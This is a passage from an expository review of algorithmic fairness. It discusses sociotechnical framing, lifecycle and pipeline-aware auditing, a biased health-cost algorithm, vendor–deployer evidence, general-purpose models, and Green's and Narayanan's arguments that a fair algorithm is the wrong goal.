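The sociotechnical frame also includes the decisions of people and institutions. For bail, that means studying how judges respond to the score and comparing who goes to jail as well as whom the tool flags.

Selbst and colleagues wrote in 2019 that almost all papers proposing fairness definitions treated the system as only the model, its inputs and its outputs. The literature review by Dolata and colleagues supports this claim and proposes combining knowledge from technical fields and social studies as a remedy. This also challenges purely social criticism, because if the result depends on both the institution and the model, a critic who ignores how the model works will misunderstand the result.

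*15 Years of Algorithmic Fairness* (Lenders and Oloo, 2024) reviewed work from computer science and law and found a growing focus on particular domains, approaches and demographic groups. This focus does not necessarily mean that researchers are studying whole decision systems, because a paper about mortgages can still cover nothing beyond the model's output.

### Five traps

Selbst and colleagues name five mistakes that follow from leaving out social context, and they suggest a remedy for each. They rely on individual cases and older research about other technologies, which are good evidence that such mistakes happen but don't show how often.

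Developers fall into the framing trap when they leave out part of the system that is supposed to be fair. In the detention example, a developer would do this by vouching for the flags without considering overrides. The remedy is what the sociologist John Law calls "heterogeneous engineering", which means designing with both people and machines in view. A company that ignored chargers, network operators, regulators and standards bodies would build a useless mobile phone. Similarly, the developers of a bail tool should study what judges do with scores and include it in their tests, though they do not need to control the judges.

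Programmers value reusable code, and the same kind of classifier can predict loan defaults, new arrests or poor performance at work. The portability trap is to assume that fairness carries over with the code. The anthropologist Madeleine Akrich studied light bulbs and generators that French engineers developed for West Africa, where the devices failed. The engineers had assumed different electrical standards and had not considered how villages might share a generator or how people would pay for power.

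Fairness methods have built-in assumptions too. Some assume that recorded data is close to the truth, and others that groups are broadly alike in whatever the model predicts. Either assumption may hold in one setting and fail in another, and even two court districts can differ too much for a tool to transfer well. Akrich used the word "script" for the way designers expect people to use a product. Selbst and colleagues want developers to write down the script, including the tool's intended uses and limits, so that others can tell whether the tool suits their setting.

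People fall into the formalism trap when they expect a formula to capture everything fairness means. A formula leaves out procedure, for example. Firing someone because of race is illegal, but firing the same person for another reason may be legal, even though the outcome is the same. Under US law, an employer whose hiring rates fail the 80% guideline can still show that a test is related to the job and necessary for the business, and the applicant can then show that the employer refused an equally effective, less discriminatory alternative. The harm an error does also depends on context. A résumé screen that wrongly advances someone wastes the employer's time on an interview, whereas a bail tool that wrongly flags someone may keep that person in jail. People also disagree politically about what fairness requires, and their views change, so writing one definition into code means taking a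 side in that disagreement.

Developers can still use formulas as part of the remedy. Selbst and colleagues draw on Bijker and Trevor Pinch, who found that different groups want a technology to solve different problems, and that debate often ends when a powerful group considers its problem solved. Developers should therefore ask whose problem a fairness measure solves and involve people who usually have little say. They should also let people challenge a tool's results, for example by making a risk tool interpretable and giving defence lawyers a formal chance to dispute them before the judge.

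A new tool can also change the behaviour its designers took for granted, which is called the ripple effect trap. COMPAS includes a question about how many of a defendant's friends have been arrested, and defendants who guess its purpose may lie. Scores that depend on honest answers would then become less reliable. Criminal punishment has at least seven recognised purposes, including rehabilitation and deterrence, but a risk score is mainly relevant to keeping dangerous people locked up. Judges may give that purpose more weight when they have a number for it.

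The staff who use a system may have to deal with such effects, as a case at Duke University Hospital shows. The hospital uses a machine learning program called SepsisWatch to help staff identify sepsis, an often deadly condition that is hard to diagnose. According to Chen and Metcalf, the designers had planned around physicians, but nurses and technicians did most of the work of using the program and interpreting its results. The program disrupted workflows and hierarchies, and it was effective partly because staff found new ways to communicate. The case concerns the kind of staff Kaas and colleagues say fairness work neglects, though it does not involve bias between protected groups.

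Selbst and colleagues recommend learning from familiar patterns to anticipate ripple effects. When two hospitals acquired CT scanners, for example, the machines became part of an existing power struggle between radiologists and technicians. The researchers also recommend pilot studies and planning for changes in how a tool is used. For instance, a community may adopt a risk tool to reduce jailing, then elect a government that uses it to keep people in jail.

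The solutionism trap is failing to consider that the best answer may not be a technology. In 2016 US lawmakers required home health aides paid through Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, to use an app that tracks their location and logs their activities. They wanted to reduce fraud and waste, and vendors promised more efficient care. But much of an aide's work cannot be divided into separate tasks, and Chen and Metcalf report that the app made care worse and left workers feeling watched and sometimes criminalised. They cite qualitative research, which is better evidence of how aides experienced the app than of its overall effect on patients. Still, making the app equally accurate for every group of aides would not have addressed their main complaint.

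The remedy is to consider not building the tool. Before developing a bail algorithm, Selbst and colleagues would compare it with the existing human process and with policies that would make it unnecessary, such as a presumption that people charged with non-violent crimes are released before trial. They suggest checking for solutionism first and framing last, so that developers begin by asking whether a technical solution is appropriate.

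### Where the system ends

Policing, housing, schools and elections all affect how a court treats people, so a critic may object that if fairness belongs to the whole system, nobody could finish examining it. The objection is serious because the third premise of the argument applies at every boundary. An auditor who looks at detention rates instead of flags still leaves out whom the police arrest, how long people stay in jail and whether they lose their jobs. All of these can change while detention rates stay the same.

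Selbst and colleagues accept that designing for every social circumstance is impossible and that including everything would destroy the benefits of abstraction. They suggest including at least one technical and one social element and stating clearly which parts of the system a fairness guarantee covers. Stating this boundary is useful, but the minimum is too loose, because a developer could meet it by studying how clerks enter defendants' details and still ignore overrides.

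They give better guidance elsewhere, advising designers to identify which decision a fairness criterion applies to, such as the decision to detain or release someone rather than the estimate of how dangerous that person is. The boundary then depends on the claim. To claim only that a tool flags equal shares of two groups, someone can stop at the flags. The overrides must also be included if the claim is that a court detains people fairly. Similarly, the Tavistock researchers studied work groups, whole organisations and wider society as three connected levels rather than trying to analyse everything at once.

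Where evaluators draw the boundary of a system affects whose harm they count. OpenAI hired an outsourcing firm in Kenya to help build a filter for toxic language in GPT-3, a predecessor of the model behind ChatGPT. According to Chen and Metcalf, poorly paid workers there had to label material about sexual abuse, violence and racist hatred. An evaluation limited to users would treat the filter as an improvement and omit the harm to these workers.

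A sensible boundary doesn't help much if people on one side of the system do not know what happens on the other. Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak (2025), in *Algorithmic fairness as sociotechnical system*, therefore focus on the information that passes between the social and formal parts. They sort it into seven categories to help technical and social specialists align their views. In the detention example, developers would need to know how often and why officials override flags, and officials would need to know what a flag means. This makes the boundary objection easier to handle, because an auditor can start with a few exchanges of information instead of the whole of society.

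### Faults in the model itself

A model can also have faults of its own. If it recognises dark-skinned faces less reliably or mixes up two people's records, its developers should fix it even if careful staff catch every mistake. Chen and Metcalf agree that technical analysis is necessary and say sociotechnical analysis complements it. Selbst and colleagues also value technical work, but they call it a category error to apply the word "fairness" to a technology apart from its social context. They could say that the model has a fault likely to cause unfair decisions, and use the word "unfair" only for the decisions.

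Testing the model can reveal disparities that testing the whole system misses. In the earlier example, the tool flagged 40% of group A and 30% of group B, but overrides brought detention to 30% in both groups. An auditor who looked only at detention would find no difference, and would have no warning that a ten-point gap would appear if new officials followed every flag.

Bian and You (2025), in *Fairness Research For Machine Learning Should Integrate Societal Considerations*, add a reason to measure models more precisely. They cite research in which people absorbed biases from AI systems, so that small errors of judgement grew into larger ones, much more than in interactions between people. If this happens in a decision system, a bias that looks negligible in the model's output may not stay negligible, so the sociotechnical view makes it more important to measure the model well. Bian and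 You complain that many existing measures are too crude for this because they handle only one protected characteristic at a time, often with just two values. They also reject the opinion, which they have heard from reviewers and other computer scientists, that social considerations are not a computer scientist's job.

The possibility of a faulty component is therefore a reason to think that fairness can apply meaningfully to a model. This is consistent with the four-step argument, which concludes only that a model's outputs are not enough to establish fairness. Narayanan goes further and argues that a fair algorithm is the wrong goal.

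### The cost of local tools

Reuse keeps software cheap. A small county can buy a risk tool that it could never afford to develop, and it may have no staff who can study how judges use it. Selbst and colleagues acknowledge that a system designed carefully for one setting will not be portable to others, but they do not estimate the cost. Weinberg cites interviews and workshops with 48 machine learning practitioners, who expected to have trouble getting input from affected groups because they lacked resources and suitable research methods.

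The county can still reuse the code without accepting the vendor's claim that it is fair. To produce the table in the detention example, the county needs only each person's group, the tool's flag and the official's decision, which it may already have on record. Finding out why officials override flags takes more work, but it does not require a new model. Selbst and colleagues suggest that researchers who cannot work with experts in the field at least state the contextual limits of their results.

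Avoiding the expense may also just shift it to someone else. Nurses and technicians at Duke had to adapt SepsisWatch to the hospital because its designers had not planned for them, and home health aides had to cope with an app that did not fit their work. A vendor's price would not include that labour, so it should be added when comparing a standard product with a local one. For a small deployer, having no tool may be better than either.

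## The through-life view that fairness must be examined at every stage

Supporters of a through-life view want developers and deployers to examine fairness at every stage of the AI lifecycle. They think many fairness problems come from early choices whose harm appears much later, when it is hard to correct fully. At Duke, for example, nurses and technicians had to adapt SepsisWatch once the hospital was using it, but its designers could have found out who would do this work while they were still planning.

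### Causes and symptoms

By the time a system is close to release, the team has usually settled what the model predicts and which data it learns from. A team that first tests for fairness then can only address the symptoms of unfairness rather than its causes, for example by moving a cut-off or constraining the model until a fairness measure improves. Kaas and colleagues explain why teams still test only around release. Patients, defendants and applicants do not encounter a system until someone uses it, so their treatment can seem like a question for later. The gap between development and release also gives teams a natural time to pilot the system and adjust it.

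Two models can show the same bias for different reasons. Suresh and Guttag (2019), in *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm throughout the Machine Learning Life Cycle*, imagine a medical researcher whose model misses more heart attacks in women than in men. She suspects that her data include too few women who had heart attacks, and the model improves when she adds more. A co-worker builds a model to choose lab technicians from their résumés, using ratings that people gave to earlier candidates. It rarely recommends women, and adding many more women's résumés doesn't help, because the ratings were biased and the new résumés came with ratings that had the same bias.

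Suresh and Guttag describe the difference with a series of functions. Let Y be what the team wants to know, such as whether someone would be a good technician, and let X be the facts that bear on it. A sampling function, s, determines which people are in the data. Two measurement functions, r and t, turn X and Y into what the data record: X′ = r(X), here a résumé, and Y′ = t(Y), here a rating. The model is a function, f, that predicts Y′ from X′. A last function, h, covers whatever people and institutions do with the prediction, so the decision about a new person is

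d = h(f(x′), z)

where x′ is that person's record and z is any other information that affects the decision. Both colleagues changed s. This worked for the researcher because s was at fault, but her co-worker's problem was in t. He could force the model to recommend men and women at equal rates, but it would still use biased ratings to decide which women to recommend.

Late correction is still possible, since a team can replace a label or a dataset after release if it is willing to rebuild the model. Some faults also appear only after release. For example, nobody can observe how judges respond to a score until they have one. The through-life view therefore keeps the test around release, which is one of the stages Kaas and colleagues list, and adds checks before and after it.

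### Four contexts and twelve stages

Anyone who wants to examine every stage needs a list of stages, and researchers divide the lifecycle in different ways. Two of the most detailed schemes come from the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI. Leslie, Rincón and colleagues (2023), in *AI Fairness in Practice*, a workbook for civil servants, use four contexts:

- world: the discrimination and injustice that exist before a project starts;
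- data: how people collect measurements and sort one another into categories;
- design: the whole course of a project, including its development and use;
- ecosystem: the laws, markets, funding and institutions around the project.

Burr and Leslie (2021), in *Ethical Assurance*, break the project itself into smaller steps. Kaas and colleagues use a version with three phases of four stages each. (The original has thirteen stages because it separates model selection from training.)

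| Phase | Stages |
|---|---|
| Project design | Project planning; problem formulation; data extraction or procurement; data analysis |
| Model development | Preprocessing and feature engineering; model selection and training; testing and validation; documentation |
| System deployment | Implementation; user training; use and monitoring; updating or retirement |

The four contexts draw attention to things that no project team controls. If investors mainly fund health apps for people with good smartphones, a team can do everything right at all twelve stages and still add to an unequal health service. The twelve stages show more clearly who has to do what, and when. For example, telling a team to have a clinician review how it fills in missing blood pressure readings is more useful than telling it to avoid bias in design, because it gives someone a specific task.

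Kaas and colleagues present the four contexts as successive stages of a coarse lifecycle, with the ecosystem coming after deployment. This loses part of the workbook's idea, in which the ecosystem also influences which projects get funded, and the entire lifecycle belongs to the design context. A team can therefore use both schemes, the contexts to understand its surroundings and the lifecycle to organise its work.

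A list of stages can also leave some out. *Mapping the Potential of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) for Fairness* (Deck, Schomäcker and colleagues, 2024) uses eight stages, from problem formulation to use. It has no separate stage for deciding whether to build a system, training its users or retiring it, so a team that relied on the list could overlook all three. The paper usefully adds that fairness involves different aims over a system's life. Its eight aims include understanding what fairness requires, which it places at problem formulation, and giving affected people the information they need to contest a decision.

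### How unfairness enters during project design

During project planning, a team can notice that a system will serve some people badly no matter how accurate it is. The Alan Turing Institute's *AI Fairness as a contextual and multi-valent concept* gives the example of a chatbot that replaces a staffed medical helpline. The chatbot may give many callers good advice but shut out older or poorer people who have trouble using the app. Planners could learn this by talking to those callers before anyone builds a model.

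At problem formulation, the team turns a practical aim into something a model can predict. An agency may want to know which children are at risk, but its records show only outcomes such as whether a child entered care within six months of a social worker's visit. If social workers remove children from poor families more readily, a model that predicts removal will rate those children as higher risk. Even small changes to the label can matter. *Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness* (Black, Naidu and colleagues, 2023) cites research on tax audits, where a model could predict either how much tax a person had misreported or whether the amount exceeded a threshold. The choice greatly changed whom the model selected. A team can compare possible labels before it trains a model.

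Data extraction can leave people out. A team modelling an infectious disease may be interested in all adults but have data only on those considered ill enough to screen. Suresh and Guttag call this representation bias. The team can catch it while collecting data by comparing the sample with the people the system will serve.

During data analysis, people can misread a real pattern. Leslie and colleagues describe a pneumonia model in which patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying. Doctors had been sending these patients straight to intensive care as a precaution, which halved their risk. A hospital that treated asthma as a sign of low risk might deny these patients the care that had protected them. Someone who knew how the wards worked could have explained the pattern as soon as an analyst found it.

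### How unfairness enters during model development

Preprocessing includes deciding how to handle missing data. Kaas and colleagues discuss a tool that predicts high blood pressure in people with type 2 diabetes. Its developers selected 42,000 of 476,000 patient records and filled in missing values with the average from other patients. If one group visits clinics less often, more of its values will be averages taken mostly from patients outside the group. Black and colleagues cite medical research in which different ways of filling in missing values gave very similar overall performance but different gaps in accuracy between groups. At this stage, a team can try several methods and compare the results by group.

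When developers select and train a model, the most accurate candidate overall may be one of the worst for a small group. Compressing a model can also make it worse for small groups, because a model with limited capacity keeps information about the most common features and loses accuracy on rarer ones. Suresh and Guttag call this learning bias. Developers can catch it by comparing the candidates' results for each group before choosing one.

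Fairness testing can fail because the testers compare the wrong groups. In a hypothetical case from Leslie and colleagues, a tool that helps family doctors diagnose skin conditions performs equally well across ethnic groups. Clinicians in pilot studies then report that it often misdiagnoses patients with dark skin. The tool works better for black patients with lighter skin than for those with darker skin, but the average for all black patients had hidden the difference. The developers could have found this before the pilots by comparing the tool's performance across skin tones.

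Poor documentation prevents other people from finding faults. If an AI tool's developers report only its overall accuracy, a hospital whose patients are mostly elderly cannot tell whether the tool suits them. The hospital can ask for results by age before buying it.

### How unfairness enters during deployment

At implementation, a deployer may use a model for a purpose that its developers never tested. Courts, for example, have used tools designed to predict future crime to help decide how long a sentence should be. Suresh and Guttag call this deployment bias. A court could prevent it by deciding in advance what its officials may use a tool's scores for.

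User training should teach staff how much weight to give a prediction. Kaas and colleagues ask whether a clinician should treat the diabetes tool's prediction like a second opinion from a junior or a senior colleague, and whether the hospital will punish a clinician who disagrees with it. Without clear answers, similar patients may receive different care depending on who sees them, and clinicians may take the blame for the system's mistakes. Practice cases before launch would show whether staff understand their role.

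Once the system is in use, the population it serves may change, and there may be nobody responsible for noticing. Hospitals might expect clinicians to monitor a tool because they are nearby, without giving them time for it or access to its overall results. Burr and Leslie recommend setting thresholds for action early, for example during project planning, so that the team can spot a change when it first appears in the figures.

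Updating a model can make earlier evidence of its fairness obsolete. The team can catch a new fault earliest by running the same tests on both versions before the new one replaces the old.

### A health programme that predicted cost

The best-known example of an early choice with unfair results comes from American health care, where health systems use commercial algorithms to identify patients with complex needs and offer them extra help. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, examined one such algorithm, which affected millions of patients. The study found that black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same risk score, and had more signs of uncontrolled illness.

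The algorithm used the predicted cost of a patient's care as a stand-in for how ill the patient was. Because access to care is unequal, health systems spend less on black patients than on equally ill white patients. A model can therefore predict cost accurately and still underestimate black patients' needs.

Suppose two patients each have four chronic conditions. One receives $10,000 of care a year, and the other, who has trouble getting appointments, receives $7,000. A model that predicts both amounts perfectly will rank the first patient higher, and a programme for patients with predicted costs above $8,000 will admit only the first. If developers check the predictions against actual costs, they will find no errors for either patient.

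In the real programme, black patients made up 17.7% of those who received extra help. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that removing the disparity would raise their share to 46.5%.

The researchers traced the problem to the label by testing how cost related to other measures of illness, such as the number of active chronic conditions. According to Black and colleagues, the relationship differed between black and white patients. This test requires bills and diagnoses but no trained model, so the developers could have run it during problem formulation.

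The researchers took their results to the manufacturer, which confirmed the bias in national data on more than 3.5 million patients. Together they tried a new label that combined predicted cost with predicted health, measured by the number of active chronic conditions. Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias* reports that this reduced the bias by more than 80% on one measure. This does not mean that the new label would bring the share of black patients to 46.5%, because that estimate describes a programme without the disparity.

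The case strongly supports examining labels before training. It also weakens the claim that statistical tests around or after release can detect only symptoms. Obermeyer and colleagues found the fault in an algorithm already in use by statistically comparing people with the same score. In effect, they tested calibration within groups, with illness as the outcome. This worked because they had a measure of need independent of the label, which a routine test against later costs would have lacked.

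### From a list of stages to a diagnosis

Black and colleagues call their version of this approach "pipeline-aware". The pipeline is the series of choices a team makes in building and using a model. When a model gives an unfair result, the team lists the choices that could have caused it, then tries alternatives and retests the model until the result is acceptable. The team continues to test and update the model while it is in use.

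Their survey partly supports the complaint about timing that Kaas and colleagues made without a count. Searching mainly for work from 2018 to 2022, they collected about 1,000 papers with terms such as "fairness" or "disparity". Only about 300 identified, measured, reduced or documented unfairness arising from a specific stage. Most of these concerned statistical modelling, and very few dealt with whether to build a model at all. Some of the other 700 may not have needed to consider the lifecycle, for example because they proved a theorem, so the count is better evidence of where researchers focus than of what they overlook.

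People can know the stages of the pipeline and still struggle to diagnose a fault. Black and colleagues gave 37 graduate students, who had all taken a machine learning course, a 45-minute lecture on the pipeline with examples. The students then had 30 minutes in teams to explain a harm in a field of their choice and suggest a remedy. Many named causes that could not have produced the harm. A team studying child welfare blamed a tool's unfairness to black communities on its use of only three racial categories, though it is hard to see how this could have raised those communities' risk scores. Others simply proposed collecting more data. Experienced developers might do better than this one class, which had little time, but Black and colleagues say they have seen similar difficulties among practitioners.

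An investigation of the lender Upstart shows the limits of searching for a fairer model at only one stage of the pipeline. In 2020 Upstart agreed to an inquiry after civil rights advocates objected to its use of information such as the name of an applicant's college. Relman Colfax, a civil rights law firm, found a legally relevant gap between the selection rates of black and white applicants. The firm then tested different combinations of input features and found a less discriminatory model that was somewhat less accurate, but by then Upstart had updated its own model. Black and colleagues suggest that better tools for examining the whole pipeline might have helped the firm find an alternative sooner.

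A 2023 survey found that proposals for checking whether a model is worth building had not been evaluated in practice. It also found that nobody had tested in a real project whether "datasheets", a widely known way to document a dataset, prevent mistakes in collecting data. The evidence that unfairness can enter at many stages is therefore much stronger than the evidence that checking every stage produces fairer systems.

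### Scope and timing

The sociotechnical and through-life views often appear together, but someone can accept either without the other. Scope is how much of the decision system people examine, and timing is when they examine it. Combining two options for each gives four kinds of check:

| | Done once | Kept up |
|---|---|---|
| Model outputs | A single test of outputs detects gaps in flags or errors at the time. It misses later changes and what officials do with the flags. | Continuous monitoring of outputs also detects gaps that open later, for example after an update. It still misses what officials do. |
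| Decision system | A single assessment of the decision system can detect a poor choice of label, unequal overrides or barriers to appeal. It misses later changes in the model, staff or rules. | A maintained assessment of the decision system can detect changes in any part it covers and help people trace their cause. It misses anything nobody records or includes. |

The earlier tool flags 30% of people in each of two groups. In January, officials detain everyone it flags. In June, new officials start overriding a quarter of the flags in group A, so detention in that group falls to 22.5% while group B's rate stays at 30%. Testing the tool's outputs, whether once or every month, shows no gap because the tool still flags both groups equally. A single assessment of the decision system in January also shows no gap, since detention rates are equal then, and the assessment must be maintained to reveal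 the difference in June.

More frequent checks cannot make up for a narrow scope. A health system could have compared predicted with actual costs every month for years without finding the fault in its algorithm. One broad assessment before launch could have found it by asking whether cost was a fair stand-in for need. (A test of outputs can also find a faulty label, but only if the testers have an independent measure such as illness.)

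Continuous monitoring also falls short of a through-life approach because it usually starts after the team has chosen the problem, the label and the data. However, it has more ready-made software than any other kind of repeated check. Black and colleagues describe several tools that track fairness measures while a model is running, including Amazon's SageMaker Clarify. Their survey found no techniques for addressing bias that arises when people take part in the decisions.

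A maintained assessment of the decision system is the most informative of the four, but it also takes the most work, because someone has to collect records from several organisations and revise the conclusions when anything changes. The assessment could take the form of an assurance case, a structured argument that links claims about a system to evidence. A small deployer may learn more from one careful review of the label and the overrides than from a dashboard its staff don't read.

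### Vendors and deployers

Many organisations buy their models, so there may be no single party with evidence about the whole lifecycle. The vendor knows how it chose the label, where the data came from and which alternatives it rejected. The deployer knows who its clients are, when staff override the model and who appeals. Of the functions above, the vendor can examine s, r, t and f, while the deployer can observe h.

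Dividing the work between a vendor and a deployer can make each side's evidence misleading. A vendor may truthfully report equal error rates on its test data, but those rates may not hold for a deployer's clients, who differ from the people in the data. A deployer may see that one group receives less help but be unable to tell whether the cause is the label, the sample or its own staff. It might then retrain staff when the fault is in the model.

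The health algorithm shows that the two sides can learn a lot by combining evidence. The researchers compared scores with patients' illnesses, and the manufacturer could then check the result on a much larger population and work on a new label. But this depended on outside researchers finding the problem and on the manufacturer being willing to cooperate. A deployer can make cooperation more likely by asking for it before signing a contract, when it can still choose another vendor. It could ask for the label's definition, results for the groups it serves, and notice of any update. In return, it could offer data on overrides and outcomes.

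### Models built before their uses are known

General-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, do not fit the usual order of the lifecycle. Developers train the model first, and thousands of other organisations may then decide what problems to apply it to. Until one of them chooses a use, there is no decision to examine, no population whose base rates can be measured, and no outcome Y from which to calculate an error rate.

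Developers can still test for some kinds of unfairness at the start. Suresh and Guttag distinguish allocative harm, which withholds resources or opportunities from people, from representational harm, which stigmatises or stereotypes them. Representational harm can spread through word embeddings, an earlier technique that represents words as lists of numbers learned from large collections of text. Embeddings associate "nurse" with women and "engineer" with men, and those learned from one decade's text reflect that decade's biases. Developers used them in chatbots, translation and speech recognition, so a stereotype could pass into many products. The embeddings' original developer can look for such associations without knowing what those products will be.

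Allocative harm depends much more on how a model is used. An employer that ranks job applicants with a language model has to consider which applicants it wrongly rejects. A welfare office that uses the same model to answer questions has to consider who loses money because of wrong advice. The developer cannot cover both uses with a single test.

A general model may also misinterpret the language of a particular community. Researchers who studied Twitter posts by gang-involved young people in Chicago hired people from the community to interpret them. Certain emojis and hashtags had local meanings that general language tools missed, and some phrases that looked aggressive were lyrics by a local rapper. Suresh and Guttag call this aggregation bias, which occurs when one model treats groups alike even though the same input means different things for each. People have a reason to check for this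 bias in these young people's posts only if they know the model will be used on them.

A deployer therefore has to begin its own lifecycle, in which it procures the general-purpose model much as it would a dataset. It still has to plan the project, formulate the problem, test the finished application on its own cases and train its staff. If the developer replaces the model, the deployer has to repeat the tests, because the earlier results came from a version it no longer uses.

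General-purpose models make an old problem in technology policy worse. Burr and Leslie discuss David Collingridge's dilemma, which is that people struggle to foresee a technology's harms before they use it and may be unable to trace or correct those harms once they are using it. With a general-purpose model, the developer has far more uses to foresee, and the deployer has less information for tracing a fault. Leslie and colleagues give the example of a public service that customises a chatbot built on a language model trained on billions of pieces of internet data. If the chatbot insults people from one ethnic group, the service can change its own instructions, filter the answers or withdraw the chatbot, but it cannot change the model's training data.

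## The view that a fair algorithm is the wrong goal

A court could choose its labels carefully, monitor every override and keep detention rates equal for all groups, and still jail many people without good reason. Some critics therefore want a different starting question as well as broader tests of fairness. Ben Green of the University of Michigan and Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist, first ask what an institution would have to do to treat people justly, and then whether an algorithm would help.

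### Formal and substantive fairness

Green (2022), in *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness*, borrows the distinction between formal and substantive equality from law and philosophy. Formal equality means treating like cases alike when making a decision. Substantive equality means removing social conditions that let some groups dominate others. A college that judges everyone by the same grades and test scores satisfies formal equality, even if black applicants had far fewer educational opportunities. Green considers most fairness work formal, because it examines a decision procedure and takes people's circumstances and the consequences of the decision as given.

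Green illustrates the problem with a perfect risk tool. Suppose the police will rearrest 500 of 1,000 people in one group and 300 of 1,000 in another, and the tool flags exactly those people. Because it makes no mistakes, it satisfies both error-rate equality and predictive parity, and the impossibility results no longer apply. But a court that follows it will detain 50% of the first group and 30% of the second. If the first group's higher rate results from past discrimination, the court is detaining people partly because of an earlier injustice. Green argues that this is the case for black Americans, and that biased arrest records explain only some of the difference. Measuring statistical parity would reveal the gap, but the court could close it only by detaining people who would not be rearrested or releasing people who would.

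Green accepts the mathematics of the impossibility results but attributes the dilemma to two conditions: an oppressed group has the "negative" outcome more often, and the institution punishes people for it. He proposes a response to each, drawing on the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson and the legal scholars Martha Minow and Joseph Fishkin. The relational response reduces the disparity before the decision, for example by giving black and white children equally good schooling. The structural response reduces how much depends on the decision, for example by creating more ways to live comfortably without a degree.

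Chouldechova's simple penalty policy, in which the gap in average penalty is the extra penalty times the gap in flag rates, makes the difference clear. With invented figures:

| | Flag rates | Extra penalty for a flag | Gap in average penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reform | 50% and 30% | 10 months | 2 months |
| Relational response | 35% and 30% | 10 months | 0.5 months |
| Structural response | 50% and 30% | 1 month | 0.2 months |

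Only the relational response weakens the mathematical conflict between the fairness measures, which depends on unequal base rates. The structural response leaves that conflict unchanged but reduces how much people lose, whichever measure the court chooses.

### Pretrial reform in three steps

Green turns these ideas into a procedure and applies it to pretrial detention. Reformers first ask whether the disparities in the data reflect a social hierarchy, and whether the decisions make that hierarchy worse. If both answers are no, Green thinks the usual fairness methods are appropriate. For pretrial detention, he answers yes to both. He attributes the racial difference in reoffending to oppression and cites evidence that detention makes people more likely to be convicted and less likely to find work later.

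The second step is to choose reforms. Relational reforms include widening access to education, welfare and affordable housing, all of which reduce crime in the studies Green cites. They also include repealing laws that governments used to subjugate minorities. The most direct structural reform is to detain fewer people, whatever their risk. Several jurisdictions stopped seeking detention for people arrested for misdemeanours and non-violent felonies, and saw no increase in reoffending. This is encouraging, although places that choose such a reform may differ from other places. Courts can also respond to high risk with social and material support, as some American programmes already do.

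Reformers consider algorithms only at the third step. Several states use them to clear eligible criminal records, which probably helps poor people and minorities most. Statistical analysis has also helped campaigners against stop-and-frisk, a practice in which police stop and search people on the street. A risk model might still be worth using if people with high scores were given help instead of being jailed.

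Most of the disagreement will be about the first step. Green admits that its questions have no neutral answers, and that supporters of formal fairness tend to answer no even about bail. He wants disadvantaged communities to have a significant say because he thinks they are generally better at recognising hierarchy. Someone who rejects his diagnosis can follow the same procedure and still return to focusing on error rates, but they at least have to defend treating a disparity as a technical problem.

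### A COMPAS without racial disparity

Narayanan imagines that ProPublica had investigated COMPAS and found no racial disparity, and asks whether courts would then be using it justly. Courts would still be jailing people for crimes those people had not committed and might never commit. Defendants might be unable to understand or challenge their scores, and the tool might delay deeper reforms. None of these objections depends on the tool making more mistakes about one race. Narayanan complains that the focus on disparities has drawn attention away from whether detention based on risk is legitimate, a question he does not try to settle.

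Hiring software has a similar problem. Vendors advertise that their products have passed bias audits, but Narayanan knows of no vendor that has let independent auditors test whether its product predicts job performance. Journalists who tested Retorio, a video analysis tool, found that the same applicant scored much higher when they digitally added glasses or a bookshelf. A tool like this could select men and women at equal rates and still be useless. Employers mostly use such tools for jobs like retail and call-centre work, so people on low incomes have to put up with them more often, and a measure that compares applicants for one job cannot detect that disparity.

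In about a decade of work on algorithmic fairness, Narayanan finds few harms that people could both understand as discrimination and adequately remedy. One reason he gives is that a disparity may be a symptom of a failing institution, which needs reformers who know it well. Another is that people may chiefly lack procedural protections such as explanations and appeals. In the Netherlands, a scandal over an automated system used to accuse people of welfare fraud brought down the government in 2021. Equal rates of false accusation across groups would not have given anyone a way to clear their name. Agencies and vendors resist procedural protections because appeals require staff, and they often automate to save on staff.

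The third reason is political. In 2016 journalists found that black residents were less than half as likely as white residents to live in areas where Amazon offered free same-day delivery. Amazon said it had chosen the areas based on cost and efficiency. Narayanan thinks democratic politics should decide how far a company should make up for a history of segregation, because no fairness measure can settle that question.

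He concedes several successes, including Meta's correction to its housing ads, Amazon's decision to scrap a gender-biased résumé screener, and British police's changes to a risk tool over concerns that it flagged too many people from poorer neighbourhoods. He credits public scrutiny and legal pressure for these changes, and considers this accountability a notable achievement of the fairness movement.

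These cases make "category error" seem too strong. If calling an algorithm unfair were simply a confusion, Amazon and the police would have had nothing to correct. The evidence better supports the weaker claim that making an algorithm fair often does little for the people it affects. Even this claim is based on well-known cases. Developers who fix a disparity before release rarely make the news, so Narayanan may underestimate how often correction works.

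### Designing an algorithmic bureaucracy

Narayanan would rather ask how to design "algorithmic bureaucracies", public or private organisations that make decisions through a combination of officials, rules and software. He considers three levels: the organisation's goals, the policies meant to achieve them, and decisions about individual cases.

In 1959 the political scientist Charles Lindblom observed that administrators seldom rank their values and then look for the best policy. They compare actual policies and discover what they value by choosing between them. A predictive model, by contrast, needs a stated objective in advance, which makes goals harder to leave vague, and the engineers who build it may pick whichever objective is easiest to program. Narayanan says that algorithms for allocating organs have prioritised maximising benefit over considerations such as what patients deserve,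 with little public debate. He suggests that officials revise their goals after seeing the policies a model produces from them.

He defends discretion in individual cases. Viana Ferguson, who moderated content for Facebook, saw a picture of a white family with a black child and a caption that implied the child was a pet. She could not persuade her manager to remove it, apparently because no rule covered an insult that depended on the picture and caption together. Judges also sometimes override risk scores for moral reasons that the designers left out, such as the lower culpability of young defendants. An evaluation that counted every override as an error would penalise these judges.

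Narayanan still wants researchers to measure, but he wants them to measure a wider range of things. He, Barocas and Hardt write in their textbook chapter *A broader view of discrimination* that only a small fraction of possible fairness interventions are technical fixes. An employer could, for instance, recruit more widely among underrepresented groups without changing its algorithm. Narayanan notes that researchers have studied the costs and benefits of such policies much less than the trade-off between accuracy and fairness. He discusses two studies that are examples of this broader kind of measurement.

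### Weighing jail against crime

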